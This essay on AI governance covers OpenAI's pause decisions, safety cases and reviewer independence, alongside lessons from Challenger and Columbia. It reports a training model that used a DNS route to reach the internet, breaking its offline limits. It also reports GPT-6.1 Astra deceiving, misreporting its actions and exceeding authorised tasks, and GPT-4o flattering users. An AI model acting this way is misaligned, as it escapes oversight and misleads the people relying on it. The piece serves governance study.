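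Hardly any of these documents deal with contracts, and none sets up a review for public pledges. Anthropic's is a partial exception, since in 2024 the Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties included reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. A duty to review is weaker than a power to approve, and the test was narrow because the policy covers catastrophic risks from models. A clause on buying Americans' location records could have passed. No public account shows whether the officer reviewed Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon.

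The gaps in procedure at Meta and xAI matter less than they might, because a fuller procedure would still leave the decision with the same person at each company. Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes, so he could remove directors who overruled him. The independent board committees promised in the White House Accord would help there mainly by ensuring that someone outside management saw the objection.

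### OpenAI's stage reviews and safety cases

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added safety reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before public release. OpenAI explains that it must rely more on the model's alignment and on system-wide controls as the model gains wider access.

These reviews cover a period that the older rules largely missed, when a model is already powerful but has no launch date. They also let reviewers object earlier, when holding a model back is less disruptive. Withholding it from employees loses some productivity, but does not require an executive to break a promise to customers.

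OpenAI is vaguer about who makes the decision. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. "May" could mean that the group reviews only difficult cases, or it could be loose drafting in a post that covers everything from small experiments to product launches. Staff should find out which, because a review is much easier to pass when a team reviews its own work.

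The clearest use of safety cases so far has been in deciding whether training may continue. OpenAI wrote in September that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents of model misbehavior.

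An incident on 20 September shows why the documentation is useful. OpenAI was training a research model on a search task that it was supposed to complete offline. The model found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

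The first assumption was false, but the second held up fairly well. An alert went out after about 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Because the company had written its assumptions down, staff could see at once that the argument for continuing had failed, without having to show that the model had done any damage. Without that document, someone could have argued for a week that a few trivia questions did not justify stopping an expensive run.

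It still took about two and a half hours to stop the run after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether they should stop it. A month earlier, the company had set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert fell under that rule. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had suggested giving every review body a "big red button" for emergencies, and the person on duty at night probably needs one most. By November, a central system at OpenAI could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone still has to know that they are allowed to give that order.

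### The work OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped important work several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it halted the use of frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "great cost and delays" to frontier research but gives no total. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

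The second pause was broader. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training rewards had correctly penalised what the agent did.

No public source names the person who ordered either pause. Altman said the company paused in August because its models were improving so fast, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout. It is also unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pauses or the board committee required them. Kolter testified in the spring, so his two delays came before the pauses.

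The pauses show that safety concerns can stop very expensive work at a company racing its rivals. They are weaker evidence that a reviewer can stop an executive. As far as outsiders know, the executives agreed to the pauses, and each one followed an embarrassing incident that would have made continuing hard to defend. A decision made before the breach is more revealing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. In that account, nobody overrode a worried reviewer, and a veto would not have helped because the responders thought the problem was tolerable.

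OpenAI's handling of Astra raises the question of who interprets the framework's rule against further developing a "Critical" model without specified safeguards. OpenAI suspected from 7 August that Astra had reached the threshold, and confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that it was the first OpenAI model to do so. Between those dates, some Astra training continued under the new security controls, while many other workloads stayed paused.

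*Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it had said it would set out in advance. OpenAI can reply that it specified strict controls in August and let only compliant work go ahead, which is arguably what the halt rule demands. So whoever decided that the new controls were adequate also decided whether the rule applied, and OpenAI has not said who that was.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either pause, because tests alone stopped a product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and continued beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The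 company dropped the release the day before its annual developer conference, where it presumably wanted to present something new.

Jain said that the new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit. Customers would have paid for the persistence, so the safety team was objecting to something close to a selling point. OpenAI has not said whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model anyway. The October plan also seems to have been internal, and it would have been harder to drop if Altman had publicly promised that date to customers.

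### The Deployment Safety Board

A company can have good rules on who decides and still launch something that nobody approved. The best-documented examples involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI were supposed to use to review new models for major risks before release.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did so without the board's approval. Some of his colleagues believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position and said Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test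 beforehand.

OpenAI's directors learned by accident that Microsoft's Bing test had skipped a safety review. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the test, which Altman had not mentioned in the meeting. Directors need to know about a skipped safety review, though Altman may have thought a small trial by another company was too minor to raise. Because Microsoft ran Bing, OpenAI's reviewers could not stop the test themselves. The less careful partner can bypass a joint review unless the system that serves the model blocks any version without an approval on file.

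That winter, Hagey writes, the directors were also considering three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Altman told them that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in the New Yorker in April 2026. They reported that one of the unapproved features let customers fine-tune the model and the other used it as a personal assistant.

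The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster model OpenAI launched in November 2023, concerned whether the board needed to review it. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the model did not need the board's approval, citing Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. Murati asked Kwon, who replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that the matter wasn't a big deal.

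In recorded testimony played at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026, Murati said under oath that Altman had not been telling her the truth about the legal department's view. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of what she told him with the other people involved, and that in hindsight his knowledge of it was secondhand.

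OpenAI's most formal reply is the outside investigation it commissioned after Altman's brief dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the law firm WilmerHale had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The finding about why the directors fired him doesn't settle what he told Toner or Murati. According to the New Yorker, WilmerHale never produced a written report, so readers can't check OpenAI's account against one.

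Toner, Murati and Sutskever all came into conflict with Altman, which is a reason for some caution about their accounts. He might also have misheard somebody or treated a casual remark as advice. But Toner checked his statement against the board's records, and Murati checked what he told her against the lawyer's answer, so neither account depends only on an impression of his character. Whether he lied or was mistaken matters little to a reviewer, because the company would have launched unreviewed features either way.

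### Asking for the signed record

Toner and Murati both caught the error by going to the source. Anyone who hears that "safety has approved this" or "legal says we don't need a review" should do the same, and ask for the record that the reviewers signed. A message reporting that they approved something is not a substitute, even if it comes from the chief executive. A useful record is short:

- the exact model version, contract draft or wording that the reviewers saw
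- the decision, with any conditions and the date on which it lapses
- the names of those who made it, and of anyone who dissented
- what they did not assess

The first item would have prevented the confusion over GPT-4's features. "The board approved the GPT-4 changes" can be an honest summary of a meeting that approved one change and postponed two, but three separate entries make errors much less likely. An exemption also needs a record, written by the person who granted it. If Kwon had believed that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, he could have written that in one sentence, which would have taken less time than sorting out the disagreement.

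An executive who overrides reviewers should record the decision on a separate, signed page. The page might read, "The Safety Advisory Group recommended against this release on 4 May. I have read its reasons and am releasing the model because the affected feature will be switched off." Having to write the second sentence will make some executives reconsider, and the page will protect those who go ahead and turn out to be right. The company should send a copy to the board committee the same day, since under OpenAI's appendix the committee has to find out about an override for itself.

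Staff can backdate records or sign them without reading them, and a company that requires a form for every minor update will soon have people signing dozens a week. A junior reviewer may also feel that asking for proof amounts to calling the chief executive a liar. The easiest way to avoid this is to make the request automatic, so that the release system blocks any release without a reference number, the communications team won't publish without one, and nobody has to decide when to be suspicious.

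Staff should be able to look up the entries too, except those the company has to keep secret. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

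## Defending a technical objection against a deadline

A signed record makes an objection hard to misreport but doesn't make it convincing. Reviewers are in the hardest position when they have a real reason to worry but very little data, and everyone else regards the launch date as settled. When somebody senior asks whether they can prove there is a problem, they have to admit that they can't.

The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 were defending a technical objection against a deadline. They lost the argument, and seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, questioned most of the people involved, so readers can follow the argument almost hour by hour.

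### The night before the launch

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Pairs of rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas, and a serious leak could destroy the vehicle. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol calculated that those rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

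On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the planned launch time in Florida the next morning was about 26°F (-3°C). They raised the problem of the cold with NASA that evening, and a second conference call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, with about 14 charts, some handwritten.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, explained that a cold ring is harder and moves into place more slowly. If the first ring took longer than about 170 milliseconds to seal, he was much less confident that the second would work as a backup. Someone asked him to quantify the concern, and he said he couldn't, though he knew the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Another participant pointed out that a launch at 75°F (24°C) had also left soot behind a ring. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left much more. He and a colleague,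 Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back in the cold.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, backed him.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the data did not change NASA's existing case for flying. He also complained, though perhaps only to the people with him in Florida, that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch. NASA had flown 24 times without a limit on joint temperature, and under Thiokol's limit it might have to wait until April.

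Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol took about thirty. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. The managers thought a ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, because rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in tests. If the first ring failed anyway, they expected the second to hold.

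At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later.

### Who had to prove what

Before a shuttle flight, the contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he didn't notice the change until days later. His team looked for proof that the motor would fail and couldn't find any. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them worked even on Challenger's last flight.

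Not everyone on the call noticed a reversal. One Thiokol manager thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him. But something similar happened the next morning with another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell was worried about ice on the launch pad and told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe. NASA launched anyway. The Rogers Commission thought NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe".

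Rockwell's vague wording made its warning easier to override. Its vice president of engineering admitted that he never used the words "no-go", and a NASA engineering director said the warning hadn't sounded like Rockwell's usual objections. Rockwell's statement, "We can't give you 100 percent assurance", is true of every launch, so a reviewer who wants a launch to wait has to say "I recommend against launching".

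### Why Thiokol changed its answer

The Rogers Commission blamed managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to the manager of the shuttle program about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument he had just had. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

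Vaughan (2004), a sociologist who spent about a decade on the Challenger case, concludes in *Theorizing disaster* that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She had started out believing the Commission, but changed her mind when she found that supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules. After each flight with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage together and judged it acceptable, and the next successful flight became a precedent for accepting a little more. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped to write the earlier risk assessments.

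Vaughan also makes a good criticism of the Commission's evidence. There were 15 working engineers on the call, but the Commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching, which may still be true, since Marshall's engineers were on the call too. NASA was also used to delaying launches. It had already delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, and the same booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months.

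Boisjoly objected to Diane Vaughan's book, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He has a point, because he and Thompson kept arguing even though they had the same profession and employer as the others at the table.

Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed the charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he complained that none of the 13 he examined plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. They drew attention to two launches, one cold and one warm, both with soot. The full record was much more alarming, because all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. Tufte thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a graph of every flight.

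Boisjoly and others replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none of it. The graph also mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, which can differ by more than 10°F. It combined several kinds of damage into one score, whereas the engineers specifically feared gas blowing past a ring that hadn't sealed in time.

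The reply seems right about what the engineers could have shown that night. But Tufte is right that flights without damage are also evidence, and a reviewer who presents only the bad cases invites counterexamples.

Better statistics would not have given Lund the proof he was looking for, though. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure, which they put at about 13% at 31°F (-1°C) and about 2% at 60°F (16°C). A 13% risk would have been enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had to show that it was safe, but not if the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, because the shuttle would probably have survived.

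Vaughan's account better explains why NASA had no temperature limit after five years of flying. It explains less well why Thiokol's managers dropped their own recommendation within half an hour of hearing that the customer disliked it, and the Commission is probably right about that. A company that fixed only its charts would still lack a limit and still have managers who give in to a customer's objection.

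### The photographs of Columbia

Boisjoly lacked data partly because nobody had supplied it. Seventeen years later, NASA's managers rejected a request for evidence while another shuttle was still in orbit.

On 16 January 2003 a large piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after lift-off. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), none of the launch cameras gave a clear view of the impact. One lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. Engineers ran a computer model that predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. They discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage, but it had been calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

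So they asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes through three separate channels. Spaceflight Now reproduces the board's account of what followed. On 22 January the military began preparing to take the images, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, but she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike.

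Those engineers then heard that they had to show a "mandatory need". When the board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. Managers wanted to know how bad the damage was before ordering photographs, but the engineers needed the photographs to show that. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who had carried the team's request, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. NASA's highest-ranking safety official left the question to the shuttle managers. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven of its crew.

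The pictures might not have helped. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told senators it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have detected the damage, CBS News reported. Ham had also reportedly said that NASA couldn't do anything about any damage it found. It is sensible to ask whether a test result could change a decision, but Ham answered that question herself. When NASA studied it at the board's request after the accident, it concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if managers had known early enough. NASA later set up a technical authority independent of its program managers.

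An executive at an AI company may refuse to give testers three more days because they have found nothing serious so far, even though they might need that time to find a problem. A fair rule is that if a manager refuses a test, nobody may cite the missing result as a reason to launch. Reviewers could abuse this rule by always asking for one more test, so each request should state the time and money the test needs and the result that would change the decision.

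### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company's testers had plenty of data, but it was the wrong kind. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

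OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, however, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of those results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the new training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up from users, and the user trial counted thumbs-up too. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers were the only part of the process that could have caught it, and they mostly complained about tone and style without identifying sycophancy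 as the problem.

By Sunday 27 April the fault was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. NASA could not reverse the Challenger launch, but OpenAI's rollback could not undo what the model had already told people either. OpenAI has not said that a deadline played any part, so the case is better evidence about decisions made with little data than about deadline pressure.

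OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and user trials look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- try some updates first on volunteers
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The first promise matters most because it gives a tester's judgment some weight against a favourable metric. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 over behaviour of this sort, including deceptiveness, but it had test results to support that decision. No public case shows OpenAI blocking a launch on testers' impressions alone.

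### Rules to agree before the argument starts

Stopping conditions are much easier to agree on while nobody knows whose launch they will delay. Mulloy reasonably complained about hearing of a new temperature limit the night before the Challenger launch. On the morning of the launch, a NASA inspection team measured about 8°F (-13°C) on part of the right booster and didn't report it, because no rule covered surface temperatures. An AI developer could decide months ahead that if two testers independently say a model's behaviour has got worse, the launch will wait until someone finds out why. Nobody can list every danger in advance, so a general condition should also stop the launch if the model will operate well outside the circumstances that testers have covered.

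People can also waive a condition so often that it means nothing. Before Challenger, Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the O-rings six times in a row. The officials in charge of the launch didn't know about the waivers, even though Vaughan is right that waivers at NASA were formal documents that followed a review. Whoever makes the final decision should see every waiver.

The chair of a launch meeting should open it by stating who bears the burden of proof, in a sentence such as "If we leave this room unsure whether the safeguards work, we don't launch." If someone had said that to Lund, he might have noticed during the call that he was looking for the wrong kind of proof. Applying the rule to every minor update would paralyse a software company, so the burden should depend on how much harm a launch could do before the company can reverse it. The chair should also ask each specialist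 by name for a recommendation. On the Challenger call, the general invitation to disagree came after Thiokol had announced its decision, and Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him.

A written objection should include the evidence that would remove it. For example:

> I recommend against releasing this update on Thursday. In 4 of 30 long conversations it encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. I don't know how often this would happen with real users. I will withdraw the objection if the model, once fixed, gives no such advice in 300 new conversations. That needs two clinicians and three days.

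The number 300 comes from a statistical rule that if a problem fails to appear in *n* independent tests, its true rate is below about 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. So 300 clean conversations suggest a rate under 1%, at least for conversations like the ones tested. An executive who thinks three days is too long can offer one day and 100 conversations, and both sides can see that this only rules out rates above 3%. Boisjoly had nothing like this to offer when NASA asked him for a number. The drawback is that a reviewer who sets a target has to accept the result, even if they are still worried.

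An executive who goes ahead anyway should sign the override, and the document should include the objection in the objector's own words. The Challenger launch shows why a signature alone isn't enough. Hardy had asked for Thiokol's new recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. At about 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, saw the fax, which gave no sign of disagreement within Thiokol, and was reassured. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

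### Whether such rules make people speak up

The best evidence comes from hospitals, where junior staff also have to challenge powerful people quickly. It is mixed.

MERIT, a large Australian trial published in 2005, tested something close to stopping conditions. Researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 hospitals to introduce an emergency team that any member of staff could call when a patient's vital signs crossed a fixed threshold. The clear threshold and permission to act raised calls to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was not significantly lower in the hospitals with emergency teams (5.3 per 1,000 admissions against 5.9).

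A senior person's manner can strongly affect whether others speak up. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged questions from some students, chosen at random, and discouraged them from the rest, then deliberately made a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the others. The effect is large, but the students had just met the surgeon and had no career or launch date at stake. If it carries over even partly, Hardy's use of the word "appalled" probably discouraged objections.

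Training alone looks less promising. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, and found no significant difference in how the two groups later behaved in a simulated operating room.

An ally makes it easier to hold to an objection. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave obviously wrong answers about the length of lines. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group only a quarter as often. Judging an AI model is very different from judging the length of a line, but the result is a decent reason to send two reviewers to a difficult meeting.

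The evidence that signing a document changes the signer's behavior is poor. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted it in 2021 after outsiders found that some of the data were fabricated. So the case for signed overrides rests on their value as a record.

### The price of false alarms

A reviewer who objects on thin evidence will often be wrong, but waiting is still worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *q* is the chance that a delay would catch it, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *C* is the cost of the delay, with *L* and *C* both measured in money.

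Suppose a week's delay costs $2 million, a serious failure would cost $100 million, and a week of testing would certainly find the problem. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 2%. A reviewer who puts it at 10% should object, even though nine out of ten such delays will prove unnecessary, because ten delays cost $20 million and prevent, on average, one $100 million failure. If the testing has only a 50% chance of finding the problem, the threshold rises to 4%. If the probability of failure is 1%, the company should launch. This calculation excludes deaths and injuries, which many people would refuse to price, and is only as reliable as the reviewer's guess at the probability of failure.

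They also leave out how false alarms damage the reviewer's credibility. Colleagues who have lost a week to a problem that wasn't there will listen less carefully next time. Some of those delays will also hold back a product that would have helped people. The company often can't tell which alarms were false, because it never learns what an unreleased model would have done.

Reviewers can limit the damage by asking for the shortest delay that would answer the question, saying how confident they are, and keeping a log of their objections and what the extra testing found. The log needs careful reading because, if a reviewer's objections are right one time in ten, any six in a row are more likely than not to all be false alarms.

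## Protecting the independence of internal reviewers

An executive who can't answer a reviewer's objection may still be able to replace the reviewer, cut their budget or break up their team. Companies and regulators have tried six protections against this: a separate reporting line, a secure budget, a right to information, protection from dismissal, a personal legal duty, and an outside body that will back the reviewer. These protections have a long history in aviation, spaceflight and banking, which includes examples of how they fail.

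### Who the reviewer answers to

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. For decades the FAA chose these employees itself, and although Boeing paid them, they dealt directly with FAA engineers. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization, a newer arrangement under which the company chose the representatives and its managers supervised them. The FAA oversaw the representatives as a group, with an office of roughly 45 people for about 1,500 representatives.

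These employees approved much of the 737 MAX, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), includes results from a survey Boeing ran in 2016 while developing the aircraft. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it.

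The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular approval, and the MCAS failure had other causes, including Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But if nearly three in ten representatives were afraid to report pressure, the FAA could not conclude from a lack of complaints that there was no pressure.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the representatives a company selects and to assign FAA specialists to advise them, so that they have someone outside the company to call. It also prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a representative's work, for example through threats or harassment.

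In August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that 35% of a small sample of representatives had described pressure or other obstacles to acting independently. This finding came too early to judge the law, and Boeing later reorganised the unit. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. A disappointing pay rise is very hard to challenge, unlike a threat, which is fairly easy to prove.

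A separate reporting line is also less useful if the reviewer is too junior for anyone to listen to. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested this at 72 listed US bank holding companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). Their index of the standing of each bank's risk managers covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

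Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which the study measured by the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores tended to have lower tail risk the following year.

A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would deserve little credit for the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by controlling for stable differences between banks, but this doesn't account for changes in a board over time. However, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that US banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the newer, riskier derivatives. They attribute this partly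 to other managers policing themselves less once someone else had the job of managing risk.

The two findings are compatible, because appointing a risk officer is much easier than giving one real standing. An AI developer that appoints a head of safety but leaves them out of the meetings where executives agree on launch dates could be worse off than before.

OpenAI has improved the top of its reporting line. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee, which had originally included Altman, would become an independent board committee. The company's staff still report to executives, though. The arrangement would be stronger if the committee met the head of safety several times a year without executives present and approved that person's pay. Audit committees at listed companies already hold similar private meetings with their auditors.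 However, these meetings can become a formality, especially if part-time directors don't know enough to ask follow-up questions.

### Who pays for the review

The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the program they were supposed to check. It recommended creating a technical authority to control technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

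NASA set up a technical authority within two years and later divided it into three branches, for engineering, safety and health. A program manager still controls the budget and the schedule but cannot waive an important technical requirement alone. If the technical authority disagrees with the manager, the dispute goes up both of their management chains at once, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary. When the decision puts people's lives at risk, those people also have to consent.

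In June 2006, soon after the new arrangement began, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with foam that might break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that a delay would compress the schedule for later flights, and that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the readiness certificate but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew had a refuge.

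Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, since shuttles had also flown safely with damaged O-rings. Still, NASA handled the disagreement much better than it had before Challenger. Griffin, who made the decision, knew exactly who objected and why, and he defended it in public.

NASA's technical authorities have a separate budget, but they draw on engineers at the same centres that run the programs. Those engineers may want to work on the next program, which could compromise their independence in a less obvious way.

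At an AI company, the most important budget is computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to request chips from a research vice president who had other uses for them. The board committee could instead approve a yearly allocation of computing power for evaluation and monitoring, which executives could increase but not reduce. This would sometimes leave expensive chips idle, so the committee should let the safety team lend them out and take them back. The allocation won't help much if product teams keep hiring away the people who know how to use it.

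### What the reviewer can see

The first safety assessment of MCAS assumed that the software could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft didn't learn of the change until after the first crash. They had the legal power to ask about it but no reason to, because their paperwork described a much weaker system.

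A right to request information is a poor substitute for direct access to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from reports that other employees prepare. Its members would be more independent if they could open the test logs, try the model themselves and see which version was about to launch, without asking the team that wanted to release it.

Giving more people access to a model's weights gives thieves more targets, and reviewers who see more secrets are easier to accuse of mishandling them. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, which all three dispute. A company that gives reviewers broad access should put in writing what they may share, and with whom, before a dispute arises.

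### Whether the reviewer can lose the job

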